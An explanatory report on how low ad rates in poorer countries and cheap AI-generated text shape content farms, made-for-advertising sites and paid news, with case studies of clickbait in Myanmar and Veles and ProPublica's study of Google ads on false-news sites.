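# Cheap Generated Content and Low Advertising Rates in Emerging Media Markets

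## What a web page earns, what it costs and who else may pay for it

Generative AI models can write a news-style article, illustrate it or make a short video for almost nothing. Most free websites rely on advertising for income, and how much advertisers will pay to reach a reader depends heavily on where the reader lives. A visit from India or Indonesia earns a publisher a small fraction of what a visit from the United States does.

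Low advertising rates and cheap generated content lead some people in poorer countries to write for readers in richer ones. Some publishers put so many advertisements on a page that even a poorly paid visit covers its cost. Others sell space in their news pages to politicians, companies or states that want to spread a story. All these practices are older than generative AI, but they used to require someone to write the text. Newsrooms that still pay reporters compete with the resulting pages for the same readers and advertising money.

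Generated content means text, images or video made wholly or mostly by an AI model. "Emerging market" is a looser term. *Impact of Global Web Traffic on Revenue of News Publishers* (2024), a study by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, uses it for countries whose national income per head was 13,845 US dollars or less in 2022, including Indonesia and Malaysia.

### One page view, from the click to the payment

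Suppose someone in Jakarta taps a link to a news story. As the page loads, the publisher's software offers each empty advertising slot on an ad exchange, an online marketplace where they are sold. The offer describes the slot and whatever the publisher and its trackers know about the visitor, including a rough location. The exchange passes it to buying platforms that act for advertisers, each platform returns a bid, and the winner's advertisement appears. This takes less than 400 milliseconds, according to *Context information increases revenue in ad auctions* (2020). Buying and selling space by automated auction like this is called programmatic advertising, and the buyer usually doesn't choose the site.

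Bidders quote a CPM, the price an advertiser pays for a thousand showings of an advertisement. A bid of $2 CPM is an offer of a fifth of a cent for one showing to one person. Most advertisers want clicks or sales, and most of those who buy display space through Google Ads pay only when a user takes some action. Google's *How our display buying platforms share revenue with publishers* explains that the company pays the publisher for the showing regardless, so its software has to convert each advertiser's goal into a CPM bid. In an invented example where a new customer is worth $10 to a shop and one viewer in 10,000 becomes a customer, a thousand showings are worth $1 to the shop.

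The winner's price depends on the competition. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Many exchanges have since switched to auctions in which winners pay what they bid. Under either rule, a slot tends to sell near the publisher's minimum price when only one advertiser wants it, and for more when twenty do.

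Advertisers mostly pay to reach particular users. Ad exchanges attracted them by promising to follow a user to any site, and the industry largely dismissed the page itself as a poor substitute for data about the user. But *Context information increases revenue in ad auctions* presents evidence that buyers bid more for a showing when they knew more about where it would appear. The researchers expected better information about sites to raise prices and benefit reliable publishers. When buyers know little about a site, they have more trouble telling a careful newspaper from a page of machine-written filler.

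Publishers that use AdSense, Google's service for placing advertisements on other people's websites, receive 80% of what remains of the buyer's payment after the buyer's platform has taken its fee, according to Google's *AdSense revenue share*. Google's *Evolving how publishers monetize with AdSense* puts that fee at an average of 15% when the buyer uses Google Ads, which leaves the publisher with 80% of the remaining 85%, or 68% of the payment. These percentages are the same in every country, so a page must earn less in Jakarta than in Chicago because of the bids.

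The figure that matters to a publisher is RPM, the amount it keeps from all advertisements together per thousand page views. In the worked example in Google's *Revenue per thousand impressions (RPM)*, a site that earns 15 cents from 25 page views has an RPM of $6. CPM is the price of a thousand impressions of a single advertisement, and the difference between the two is why some websites fill their pages with ads. A page with one slot that sells at $1 CPM through Google Ads has an RPM of about 68 cents. With ten such slots, if the price held, the RPM would be $6.80, even though the article and its readers were the same.

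### Why rates differ by country

Low spending power is the most obvious cause of low advertising rates. If the average customer in a country is worth $1 to a shop instead of $10, the same advertisement shown to the same number of people is worth a tenth as much, so the shop bids less for it. The number of advertisers also matters, because prices face less upward pressure in a country where few companies buy advertisements online. Language can also keep a publisher from using a particular ad seller. Google forbids publishers to place its ad code on pages written mainly in a language that is not on its supported list, which includes Arabic and Bengali. Publishers working in unlisted languages have to find another ad seller, however many readers they have.

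Recent rates by country are rough and come mostly from companies that sell software to publishers. AsterioBid's *CPM Trends H1 2025 in Americas, Europe, and Asia* (2025) uses the company's own data and gives average rates for the first half of that year of $1.04 per thousand showings in the United States, $0.69 in the United Kingdom, $0.24 in India and $0.13 in Indonesia. An advertisement shown to an American earned about eight times as much as one shown to an Indonesian.

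Income does not fully explain these figures. AsterioBid's average for Tajikistan ($0.60) is above Germany's ($0.52), and South Korea's ($0.20) is below India's. Averages for small countries probably come from a handful of sites, so one good contract could shift them a lot. Roxot, another analytics company, surveyed two billion ad impressions on 482 websites in the summer of 2018 and also found some odd results, with mobile rates in Nigeria ($0.64) well above those in the United Kingdom ($0.34). But its desktop rates were $1.38 for the United States and $0.22 for India, so the gap between the biggest rich market and the biggest poor one already existed. The order of magnitude of these rates is safer to trust than the ranking of countries.

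Revenue per user also differs by region. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, took in $7.64 per user in the United States and Canada in the third quarter of 2025, $1.31 in Europe and $0.21 in the rest of the world, according to PPC Land's *Pinterest reaches 600 million users while revenue climbs 17% in third quarter*. The 36-to-one gap between the highest and lowest figures is much wider than the gap in CPMs, presumably because it also reflects how much people use the site and how many advertisements the company sells in each region. Rates also vary within countries. In the auctions examined in *If you are not paying for it, you are the product* (2017), median prices were somewhat lower in large cities and varied more.

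Some published CPMs are much higher, but they come from a different market. *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), from ANA, the American association of large advertisers, gives an average of $4.42 for the first quarter of 2026, but nearly half of the spending behind that number went to advertisements on internet-connected televisions. For ordinary web pages in the United States, about a dollar is a better guide. PPC Land's *US programmatic CPMs drop 32.5% in January* gives $1.08 for Google's own exchange and $1.21 for Prebid, the open-source auction software that many publishers run. The drop in the title means that the same page can earn a third less in January than in December.

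### PwC's value of a click

PwC estimated the value of a whole visit rather than a single advertisement. It used 2021 and 2022 figures from 218 news publishers in 38 countries to estimate how revenue rises with traffic, allowing for national income, the size of the online advertising market, print circulation and whether the site charges readers. A publisher with 10% more visits had, on average, 3.34% more revenue. PwC multiplied the publishers' total revenue by the ratio of those two percentages, 0.334, and divided by total visits to get what it called the value of a click. This was 6 to 8 US cents worldwide, 8 to 10 cents in mature markets and 2 to 4 cents in emerging ones.

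Google, which commissioned the study, sends publishers many visitors and has argued with them and with several governments about whether it should pay for news. A high estimate of what each visit is worth is therefore in its interest. This doesn't prove the estimate is wrong, but it is a reason to examine what went into it.

PwC's main model counted all of publishers' revenue, including printed copies, print advertising and digital subscriptions as well as online advertisements. Digital revenue made up less than a fifth of publishers' income in each of the 11 emerging markets. Print sales therefore raise the apparent value of a newspaper's web visits, and a website without a newspaper doesn't earn that money. PwC also ran two cross-checks on digital revenue alone. One used totals for whole countries and gave 0.5 to 0.7 cents a visit in emerging markets and 5 to 6 cents in mature ones. The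 other used the 140 publishers with separate digital figures and gave 0.9 to 1.2 cents and 4 to 6 cents, respectively. PwC prefers its main model because it isolates the effect of traffic, and treats the checks as rough confirmation. The checks are a better guide for a site that depends on advertising, and they show a wider gap between rich and poor markets. They put the value of a visit in mature markets at roughly five to nine times that in emerging ones, compared with three times in the headline figures.

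The sample also includes only one African country, South Africa, and leaves out Vietnam, Pakistan and Ukraine. PwC sorted publishers by the country of their headquarters, so a site in Manila with most of its readers in California would count as an emerging-market publisher. Newspapers usually have most of their readers in the country where they are based, but some businesses that make their money from generated content do not.

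### The profit on one article

For any single article the arithmetic is short:

profit = (RPM × page views ÷ 1,000) + fee from a sponsor − production cost − cost of reaching readers

At the middle of each of PwC's ranges, a visit earns 3 cents in an emerging market and 9 cents in a mature one. This example uses invented costs and assumes that readers arrive for free. Without a sponsor, a reported article that costs $150 for a journalist's time and some travel pays for itself after 5,000 visits in the emerging market and about 1,670 in the mature one. A generated article that costs 5 cents needs two visits in the emerging market and one in the mature market. A sponsor's offer of $100 to have a story published is worth about 3,330 visits in the emerging market and 1,110 in the mature one.

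Those figures are generous for a site that earns money only from advertising. If a page instead carries five advertisements, all sold at AsterioBid's average rates, and the publisher keeps all the revenue, the RPM is $5.19 for American readers, $1.19 for Indian readers and $0.65 for Indonesian readers. The table shows both sets of assumptions.

| What a reader brings in | Views to cover a $150 article | Views to cover a 5-cent article | Views that equal a $100 fee |
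|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, mature market: 9 cents a visit | 1,670 | 1 | 1,110 |
| PwC, emerging market: 3 cents a visit | 5,000 | 2 | 3,330 |
| Five ads at AsterioBid's US rate | 28,900 | 10 | 19,300 |
| Five ads at AsterioBid's Indian rate | 126,600 | 43 | 84,400 |
| Five ads at AsterioBid's Indonesian rate | 230,800 | 77 | 153,800 |

Some ad slots go unsold and the exchanges keep a share of the revenue, so the actual requirements in the last three rows are higher. An Indonesian newsroom that publishes its stories for free and sells no print edition would need roughly 250,000 views to pay for each $150 article, which few local stories are likely to reach.

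A content farm publishes large volumes of cheap material to collect advertising money. Its production costs are so low that it can profit even when nearly all its articles fail. If it generates a thousand articles for $50 in total, and ten get a thousand visits each while the rest get none, the ten bring in $300 at 3 cents a visit. A newsroom with the same results would earn the same $300 after spending $150,000.

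If the same thousand articles earn money only from advertising, ten thousand views at five ads a page bring in about $52 from American readers, which just covers the $50 production cost, but only $6.50 from Indonesian readers. So even at 5 cents an article, local advertising can't support the business in the poorest-paid markets, and an operator there has to change something else in the formula.

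### Richer readers, more advertisements or a paying sponsor

Audience arbitrage raises the RPM by producing content where living costs are low for readers in countries where advertising rates are high. An Indonesian who swaps Indonesian readers for American ones earns eight times as much from the same five slots, with the same living costs. Google takes the same share everywhere, so its commission doesn't change that ratio. Writing used to be the difficulty, because the operator needed fluent English and some sense of what interests Americans. A language model supplies the English at no extra cost, and probably much of that sense too.

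An operator can also earn more by showing each visitor more advertisements. A made-for-advertising site is designed to show as many per visitor as possible, often with bought traffic. The 4As (2023), the American association of advertising agencies, published a definition, agreed by four trade bodies, that lists the signs of such a site. Advertisements take up at least twice the usual share of the page, 30% or more on a desktop screen, and refresh rapidly. Videos start on their own, and slide shows make the visitor click through many pages to finish one story. The text is generic and often recycled. In Digiday's *The case for and against publishers buying paid traffic*, Chris Kane of the consultancy Jounce Media, who helped draft the definition, mentions 20 to 30 advertisements a minute.

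Made-for-advertising sites did well because they scored well on the measures advertisers used, with visible advertisements, human visitors and cheap space. Digiday's *WTF are made-for-advertising sites (MFAs)* (2023) recounts an ANA audit of 35 billion impressions, bought by 21 advertisers, in which such sites had 21% of the impressions and 15% of the $123 million spent. Agencies then began to block them. In the ANA benchmark their share of spending stayed between 0.4% and 0.6% throughout 2025, then rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and the ANA names "AI slop" as a growing variety of such site. The advertisers in that benchmark volunteered to have their spending audited, so they are likely to be more careful than most, and companies that never check may still be paying these sites a good deal more.

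A content farm produces a large volume of cheap material, while a made-for-advertising site has a high density of advertisements, so a content farm need not be a made-for-advertising site. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings to advertisers, has its own definition of an AI content farm. AI must have produced a substantial part of the content, the site must not clearly disclose this, and an average reader must be likely to take the text for human work. By March 2026 NewsGuard had found 3,006 such sites, more than double the number a year earlier, using an automated detector whose results its analysts then checked. Advertising pays for many of these sites, but others exist to spread propaganda, and advertising revenue hardly matters to them.

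In the formula, income from propaganda sites falls under the sponsor's fee, the only source of income that doesn't depend on how many people read the article. Paid-agenda publishing means running a story as news without disclosing that a politician, company or state paid for it. Ukrainians call such stories jeansa. The fee is most tempting where visits earn the least from advertising. A $100 fee matches the advertising income from three times as many visits in PwC's emerging markets as in its mature ones. It is also more than a page with five advertisements earns from 150,000 views in Indonesia. To pass for a news outlet, a site needs a steady run of ordinary articles around the paid one, and generated text means those now cost very little.

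This argument assumes that the sponsor pays $100 in both places. If fees fell in proportion to the value of a click, to about $33 in the emerging market, a fee would replace 1,110 visits in either market and there would be no extra temptation to accept it. Some fees surely do fall, since a local shop in a poor town has little to spend. But a candidate pays for votes and a foreign government for influence, and neither has much reason to care what readers can afford to buy. How closely fees follow advertising rates probably depends on the type of sponsor, and would have to be measured.

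### Reaching readers becomes the main cost

All the break-even figures so far assume that readers arrive for free. Established publishers get many such readers. In PwC's sample, 42% of visits in 2022 came directly, from people who typed the address or had it saved, and most of the rest came through search engines, social media and news aggregators. Smaller publishers and those in emerging markets depend more on such referrals, according to specialists PwC interviewed. A site that appeared last week under a made-up name has no direct readers, so its operator must either get the articles in front of people through a search engine or a social feed, or buy the visits.

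In the trade in bought visits, production costs drop out of the formula. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, gives the profit of what it calls bogus sites as the landing page's advertising revenue minus the cost of acquiring the user. Recycled slide shows were already too cheap to count, and the 4As definition likewise names bought traffic as the primary cost of the business. PPC Land gives the example of a visitor who costs five cents and brings in fifteen. Kane's example in Digiday has a thinner margin, with three cents paid for the click and four cents earned on the page.

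At Kane's prices, 10,000 bought visits to an article cost $300 and bring in $400. A publisher that spent $150 reporting the article loses $50, while one that had a model write it for 5 cents makes $99.95, with well over 99% of its spending going to buying visits.

The three-cent price of a click also explains why the pages are so crowded. At AsterioBid's American rate, showing an advertisement once earns about a tenth of a cent, so a visitor who cost three cents has to see 29 advertisements before the site breaks even, about as many as Kane's worst sites show in a minute. At the same price per click, an Indian visitor would have to see 127 and an Indonesian visitor 231. Clicks from poorer countries are cheaper, so the actual gap is smaller, but an operator who has to buy readers still has a strong reason to seek them in richer countries and fill the pages with advertisements.

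Respectable publishers have started buying visits too, as search engines send them fewer. Digiday reports that they worry advertisers' blocklists will lump them in with made-for-advertising sites. Kane sees nothing wrong with paying 20 cents for a visitor and losing money on the first page, provided that some of those visitors subscribe or come back unprompted. Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant to publishers who used to work at News UK, disagrees and thinks any such trade betrays what a media brand sells. He also expects AI to make serviceable articles available to everyone, so reader loyalty may soon be all that separates a good publisher from a made-for-advertising site. In the formula, a loyal reader is one the publisher doesn't have to pay to reach.

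## Clickbait in Myanmar and North Macedonia before generative AI

Before language models, anyone who wanted thousands of cheap articles needed people to copy them. In the second half of the 2010s, many people in Myanmar and North Macedonia (Macedonia until 2019) were willing to do this because Facebook or Google could pay them several times a local wage. Copying an article takes a few minutes, so their content farms had production costs almost as low as those of sites that use generated text.

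### How Facebook paid publishers

Until 2015, a link on Facebook opened the publisher's own website, and the company that sold the advertisements there, usually Google, took a share of the revenue. That year Facebook launched Instant Articles with a group of American and European publishers. Facebook hosted their stories on its own servers and opened them quickly inside its app, which gave it control of the advertising space.

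A publisher could sell that space itself and keep all the revenue. If it had unsold slots or no sales staff, it could let Facebook's advertising network, Audience Network, fill the space. Facebook then kept 30% of the revenue, according to Karen Hao's 2021 MIT Technology Review investigation, *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*. The publisher's 70% was close to the 68% it keeps when an advertiser buys through Google Ads.

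Many of the large Western publishers soon lost interest in Instant Articles. CJR's *More than half of Facebook Instant Articles partners may have abandoned it* (2018), drawing on research at Columbia University's Tow Center, reported that 38 of the 72 launch partners Facebook had named posted no Instant Articles on January 17, 2018, including the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Guardian. One day's posts are a small sample, but the Tow Center had also followed 14 publishers since 2016 and seen more of them leave than join. Critics complained of low revenue, little data about readers and poor support for subscriptions. A newspaper with its own sales team could earn more from its own pages, and one that sold subscriptions needed readers to visit its site.

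Facebook still claimed 10,000 publishers in June 2017, over 25% more than six months earlier, and the Tow Center could not tell who the new ones were. Hao's investigation gives a partial answer. Facebook had begun accepting publishers in poorer countries in 2016 and did little to check what they published. Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at the company, wrote in an internal report in 2019 that at one point as many as 60% of the domains in Instant Articles used the writing tricks of clickbait farms.

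Payments that disappointed American newspapers were large by Myanmar's standards. Hao reports that a good clickbait recipe could bring in thousands of dollars a month there, ten times the average salary. The rate per reader was surely low. At an RPM of $1, earning $2,000 a month would take two million page views. That RPM is a little less than five advertisements earn from Indian readers at AsterioBid's 2025 rates. Two million is a lot of page views, but Myanmar had about 18 million Facebook users in August 2017, and the operator had no reporters to pay.

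Facebook's feed also let an operator get up to twice as many people to click on an article by posting it on several pages.

### What Myanmar's readers got

Myanmar came online very fast. The price of a SIM card fell from about $200 in early 2014 to about $1.50 after two foreign phone companies entered the market, according to Victoire Rio's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (2020). Phones came with the Facebook app already installed, most material in the country's languages was on Facebook, and most people had little or no experience with a web browser. A news outlet that lost its place in the Facebook feed had few other ways to reach readers.

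In 2015, six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook belonged to legitimate news organizations, according to figures Hao took from CrowdTangle, a measurement tool owned by Facebook. In 2017, a year after Instant Articles opened to publishers everywhere, two of the top ten were legitimate. In 2018, all ten were fake news and clickbait sites.

A newspaper could keep all its readers and still drop out of the top ten if the farms grew faster, and Hao gives no figures for how much money the newsrooms lost. Facebook also changed its feed in early 2018 to show less news, which may have contributed to the last two newsrooms dropping out. Still, a fall from six to none in three years is large, and it happened where people read their news almost entirely on Facebook.

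Graphika, a firm that studies how information spreads online, examined a group of clickbait pages that Facebook took down in October 2020 and found mainly celebrity news and gossip. During crises, the same pages switched to political propaganda, anti-Muslim rhetoric and false claims about covid-19. Dozens of them had more than a million followers each.

After the army seized power in February 2021, operators in Cambodia and Vietnam joined in. Rio was searching Facebook's live videos to see whether friends were safe when she came across the same "live" video twice. It showed children being loaded into military trucks. Somebody had downloaded the footage, probably from YouTube, and rebroadcast it with a tool that made it look live. Hao's team hired a translator for a Cambodian tutorial video, which taught viewers to find popular YouTube videos in other languages and turn them into articles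 with an automatic converter. Shared spreadsheets listed the most popular Facebook groups in 20 countries. Rio doubts that these operators spoke Burmese, and with these tools they didn't need to. In November 2021, one post said that Aung San Suu Kyi, the deposed civilian leader, had been assassinated, and another said that she was free.

### Veles and its American readers

The operators in Veles, a town of about 45,000 in central North Macedonia, sought readers in the United States. The town's factories had closed after independence in 1991, and by 2016 about a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. Some residents had been running websites about health food, cars and celebrities for years, many with help from Mirko Ceselkoski, a self-taught marketer who began giving courses in 2011.

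The political sites came later. *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), a joint investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), BuzzFeed News and a Macedonian newsroom, traced the first one to Trajche Arsov, a media lawyer who registered USAPoliticsToday.com with a brother in September 2015. Friends copied the idea, then friends of friends, and the town had at least 100 such sites by the American election of November 2016, according to The World's *Kids in Macedonia made up and circulated many false news stories* (2016).

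Samanth Subramanian (2017) interviewed one of the imitators, an 18-year-old who went by Boris, for the WIRED feature *The Macedonian Teens Who Mastered Fake News*. Boris spoke halting English and could not have written articles about Hillary Clinton himself, so he copied five to ten articles a day from American right-wing sites. He posted the links in Facebook groups for Trump supporters, under his own name and through about 200 fake profiles. A fake profile cost about 10 cents with a Russian name and 50 cents with an American one, so all 200 cost him at most about $100. He earned money from the visits through Google's AdSense.

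Audience arbitrage gave Boris a larger audience as well as a higher advertising rate. He earned nearly $16,000 between August and November 2016, when the average Macedonian salary was $371 a month. He put his RPM at about $15, which implies a little over a million page views. Ceselkoski estimated that an American reader was worth roughly three times as much as any other. At a third of his rate, Boris would still have made more than $5,000 from the same number of page views, but he would have struggled to get that many in a country of about two million people.

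Other people made less. Hughes and Waismel-Manor interviewed three operators for *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, and each reported about €1,000 a month in extra income. Arab News' *How a Macedonian town became a ‘fake news’ epicenter* (2018) describes a 20-year-old who earned about €200 a month producing stories for investors. Locals told Hughes that six residents had each made more than a million dollars in 2016, but this is hearsay.

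The testimony from Veles should be read with some caution. Hughes conducted nine interviews, most of them unrecorded, and cut the trip short after people demanded sexual favors or €5,000 to talk. Arsov told the Macedonian fact-checking site Truthmeter, for its article *From Veles with clicks*, that foreign television crews paid locals for good stories. He said one friend showed a crew the visitor numbers of somebody else's website. Arsov has a reputation to defend, but the payments he describes would have encouraged exaggeration. Boris at least logged in to the sites in front of the reporter.

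The evidence on motives is better because it includes what the operators tried and gave up. Boris spent a week in July 2016 on false stories praising Bernie Sanders and found that Sanders's supporters wanted proof. Arsov, a libertarian with firm opinions about American politics, also tried liberal content, but found about ten liberal Facebook groups for every hundred conservative ones. Ceselkoski told Hughes and Waismel-Manor that students had tested advertisements against both candidates and that the ones against Clinton spread further and earned more. An operation trying to elect Trump would have had little reason to run those tests.

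Some people involved with the sites did care about the result. OCCRP found that Arsov had worked for months with the owners of Liberty Writers News, an American conservative site. One owner, Paris Wade, wrote more than 40 articles for USA Politics Today and later ran as a Republican for the Nevada state assembly. His brother wrote at least 670 under a pseudonym.

The suspicion of Russian involvement rests mostly on a coincidence. Anna Bogacheva, whom American prosecutors later charged over her work for Russia's Internet Research Agency, a propaganda operation, was in Macedonia in June 2015, three months before Arsov registered the first site. OCCRP's reporters found no connection between them. Hughes and Waismel-Manor found none either, but added that Russian agents might have manipulated the operators without their knowing. Interviews in Veles could not rule this out, but Truthmeter objects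 that nothing earlier in Hughes and Waismel-Manor's paper supports it.

Boris and the clickbait operators in Myanmar did much the same work, but they did damage in different countries. The Veles sites competed with American outlets for American readers. Researchers disagree about whether the sites changed any votes, and one study that Hughes and Waismel-Manor cite found that Macedonian stories were rarely among the most important of the campaign. In Myanmar, the farms took readers from the country's own newsrooms, in a market where each visit already earned little.

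### What Facebook and Google did about it

Google removed its advertisements from Boris's sites on November 24, 2016, just over two weeks after the election. Other operators panicked because Google had not paid them everything they had earned, and one believed it owed him more than $60,000. Arsov's Facebook pages, which had over two million followers, stayed up until April 2018. "When [your] Facebook page is removed, you cannot work anymore," Arsov told OCCRP.

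In August 2018, Facebook banned the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's army, along with pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed. CyberScoop's *Facebook bans Myanmar general as U.N. calls for independent investigation* reported the company's admission that it had been "too slow to act". In 2019, Facebook began checking publishers for originality and stopped paying many who copied. Rio told Hao that the checks were easy to get around. Publishers who lost their eligibility for payments could stay on Facebook and appeal to a separate team, which sometimes restored their eligibility within hours.

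Hao and Allen, who had by then left Facebook, also searched for pages that posted in close coordination, mainly for speakers of foreign languages. They found over 2,000 run from Cambodia and Vietnam, in clusters linked to Facebook's payment programs. Joe Osborne, a spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the analysis flawed and said that many of the pages had never earned anything on Facebook. But he confirmed that about half of the Cambodian pages had registered for a payment program at some point, more than the 35% Hao's team had counted. Google closed the YouTube channels that Hao identified and said they had broken its rules.

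Facebook also argued that Hao had confused spammers who want money with people who run influence campaigns. Their motives do differ, but the difference can matter little to readers, as in the Philippines. Twinmark Media, a company that ran celebrity pages, switched to promoting Rodrigo Duterte before the 2016 presidential election. Many people assumed that politicians had hired it, but former employees said they had simply noticed which stories got clicks. By the time Facebook removed Twinmark's pages in 2019, Facebook and Google had paid it as much as $8 million, a figure neither company confirmed.

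Meta ended Instant Articles in April 2023, by which time posts with links to news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds, according to afaqs!'s *Meta to end support for Instant Articles*. Meta still pays creators through newer programs, which have close to 3.8 million members, according to Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Content*. The trade in Veles had shrunk by then but survived. Truthmeter cites a 2024 Forbes investigation that found 67 foreign-run Facebook pages posing as American patriots. Of these, 33 were run from North Macedonia, and their operators had made much of the content with AI.

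### Did the payments cause the harm in Myanmar?

In August 2017, militants from the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority in western Myanmar, attacked police and soldiers. The army responded with a campaign that killed 10,000 people by conservative estimates and drove about 700,000 from their homes. Meanwhile, false stories about armed Muslim mobs went viral. Amnesty International argues that Instant Articles "supercharged" clickbait in Myanmar, with potentially disastrous consequences for the Rohingya.

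The dates weaken any strong version of that claim. Facebook's payments reached publishers in poorer countries in 2016, but Rio dates the anti-Muslim campaigns on Facebook by the army and by Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organization, to as early as 2012, and deadly riots followed a Facebook rumor in Mandalay in 2014. Payments for clicks also do not explain why the army moved large numbers of troops into the region in early August 2017, weeks before the attacks. The United Nations fact-finding mission took this as a sign that the army had planned its later operations in advance.

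Much of the hatred also came from people who were not seeking advertising revenue. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 and found thousands of hate speech posts (*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*, 2024). It found that the pages shared administrators and IP addresses, often posted the same material within minutes of each other, and formed one network with clear ties to the military. Rio describes military pages that mixed propaganda with celebrity gossip and beauty tips, as a clickbait farm would. Some of the clickbait that crowded out Myanmar's newspapers may therefore have come from the army. Hao acknowledges that nobody knows whether the false stories of 2017 came mainly from political actors or from people seeking money.

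Weak moderation helped both groups. Facebook had two people reviewing posts in Burmese at the start of 2015, four for that year's elections, and still only "dozens" in April 2018. In May 2017 its crude automatic tools deleted posts containing *kalar*, a slur for Muslims of South Asian descent that is also part of the Burmese words for chickpea and chair. Many readers had been online for two or three years at most and had little practice judging what they saw.

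Hao writes that a UN investigation found Facebook had played a "determining role" in the atrocities, a phrase that many accounts repeat. The phrase comes from the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, who was speaking to reporters about social media in general (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). The mission's more careful written report, from September 2018, describes Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and recommends an independent study of how far posts had led to violence.

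Advertising money probably added to the volume of rumors in 2017, and it gave people with no interest in the Rohingya a reason to spread them. It also helped clickbait farms displace outlets that might have corrected the rumors. The size of these effects is hard to estimate because doing so would require knowing which viral stories carried paid advertisements, and Facebook has removed many of the pages.

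Hate speech has continued on Facebook in Myanmar since Instant Articles ended. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar tracked 232 Facebook posts that international law would allow or require a state to restrict, and published the results in *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). More than half targeted the Rohingya. After a month, 100 were still online. The group reported all 100. Facebook deleted three, then 13 more on appeal, leaving 84. The researchers could not determine whether the people who wrote the posts earned any advertising revenue from them.

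## Google advertising on false-news sites in the Balkans, Turkey, Brazil and Africa

Google stopped paying Boris, the teenager from Veles, in November 2016, when the town was already world news. Publishers of false stories in Serbian, Turkish or Portuguese drew far less attention from abroad. Six years later, ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, tested whether Google was paying them. Its report, *How Google’s Ad Business Funds Disinformation around the World* (2022), found that 26 of the 30 most prolific publishers of false claims in Serbia, Croatia and Bosnia were earning money from Google.

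### ProPublica's test

ProPublica's reporters started from 17 lists of false articles and unreliable websites that nine fact-checking and monitoring organizations had compiled. The lists held more than 13,000 articles that were still online and over 8,000 websites. About three-quarters of the articles came from the Bosnian fact-checking program Raskrinkavanje. The reporters removed older articles and links to social media, and kept only the worst-rated entries from lists that graded them.

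Between August 23 and September 13, 2022, the reporters ran every address through a scraper, a program that opens web pages as a browser would and saves what comes back. It recorded each request a page sent and any reply from Google's advertising servers. The reporters had identified ten pairs of request and reply that mean Google is supplying an advertisement. They did not count a request alone, because a page that Google has cut off may keep requesting advertisements without receiving any. To check a whole website, the scraper opened the home page and one other page picked at random, since some sites keep their home pages free of advertising.

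The reporters checked the results by hand. They visited every site on the shorter lists and a random sample of pages from the longer ones, about 70 per list, which gave a 10-point margin of error at 90% confidence. The scraper had not wrongly counted any page as carrying Google advertisements, but it had missed some that did, usually because the site had blocked it or a consent form was in the way. Its false-negative rate ranged from 0% to 13%, so the true shares are probably a little higher than the published ones.

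| List | Carrying Google advertisements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish websites | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Balkan websites | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| Brazilian websites | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Websites from Spain | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Latin American websites | 19 of 49 | 39% |
| German-language websites | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| False African articles in French | 29 of 44 | 66% |
| False African articles in English | 38 of 66 | 58% |

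For English, ProPublica used ratings from NewsGuard, the company that counts AI content farms, and found that Google had placed ads on 13% of the sites NewsGuard considered unreliable. The figures for other languages ranged from 33% to 90%, and ProPublica took the gap as a sign that Google chooses its English-language publishers more carefully.

### How much the comparison can bear

Some of the gaps in the table are too small to be meaningful. ProPublica presents the African articles as evidence of unequal treatment within a region, but the two shares would have been about equal if four fewer French articles had carried advertisements. Advertisements appeared on 10 of 30 German-language sites and 45 of 50 Turkish ones, a gap too large for chance or the scraper's mistakes to explain. Even if the scraper missed 13% of the German-language sites that had advertisements, the correct count would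 be only 11 or 12.

The way the organizations built their lists is a bigger problem. Raskrinkavanje named the 30 sites it had most often caught publishing false claims. Outlets that publish hundreds of stories a day get caught more often than small ones, so this kind of count favors large commercial publishers, which nearly always sell advertising. One of ProPublica's examples, an article claiming that cat owners don't catch covid-19, ran on the website of Blic, one of Serbia's best-known tabloids. Netlab, a lab at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, took its Brazilian sites from links shared in political WhatsApp and Telegram groups. NewsGuard's reviewers rate sites one at a time against fixed criteria. The lists' different mixes of obscure and famous sites may therefore explain part of the difference between 13% and 87%.

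A baseline would help to separate the two explanations, but one exists only for the sites NewsGuard rates. Of all 7,739 sites on its list, reliable and unreliable, 54% carried Google advertisements. The share was far lower among unreliable English-language sites, so a poor record does seem to make a site less likely to carry them, whether because Google drops it or because it never applied. ProPublica had no figure for Turkish or Serbian news sites in general. Without one, nobody can tell how much a bad record lowers a Turkish publisher's chance of earning money from Google.

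The Latin American list's 39% is slightly below the figure for Spain and less than half the figure for Brazil, the region's largest market, so neglect of poor countries alone doesn't explain these results either. Chequeado, the Argentine fact-checking organization that supplied the list, gathered the names from its partners in ten countries.

Even so, Google was paying most of the sites in Turkey, the Balkans and Brazil that local fact-checkers had publicly identified as publishing false news.

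### What Google's rules forbid

A false article with a Google advertisement on it does not always break Google's rules. The company's *Unreliable and harmful claims* policy bars publishers from earning money on demonstrably false claims that could significantly undermine an election or trust in the democratic process. It also covers harmful health claims and claims that contradict the scientific consensus on a current major health crisis or climate change. Google began enforcing the climate rule, the newest of these, in November 2021. The policy does not cover invented crimes, most political lies or stories about chemtrails (the belief that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals).

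Google also applies the policy mainly to individual pages. It removes advertisements from an article that breaks the rules and acts against the whole site only once violations pass an undisclosed threshold. In principle, all 26 Balkan sites could have been below that threshold.

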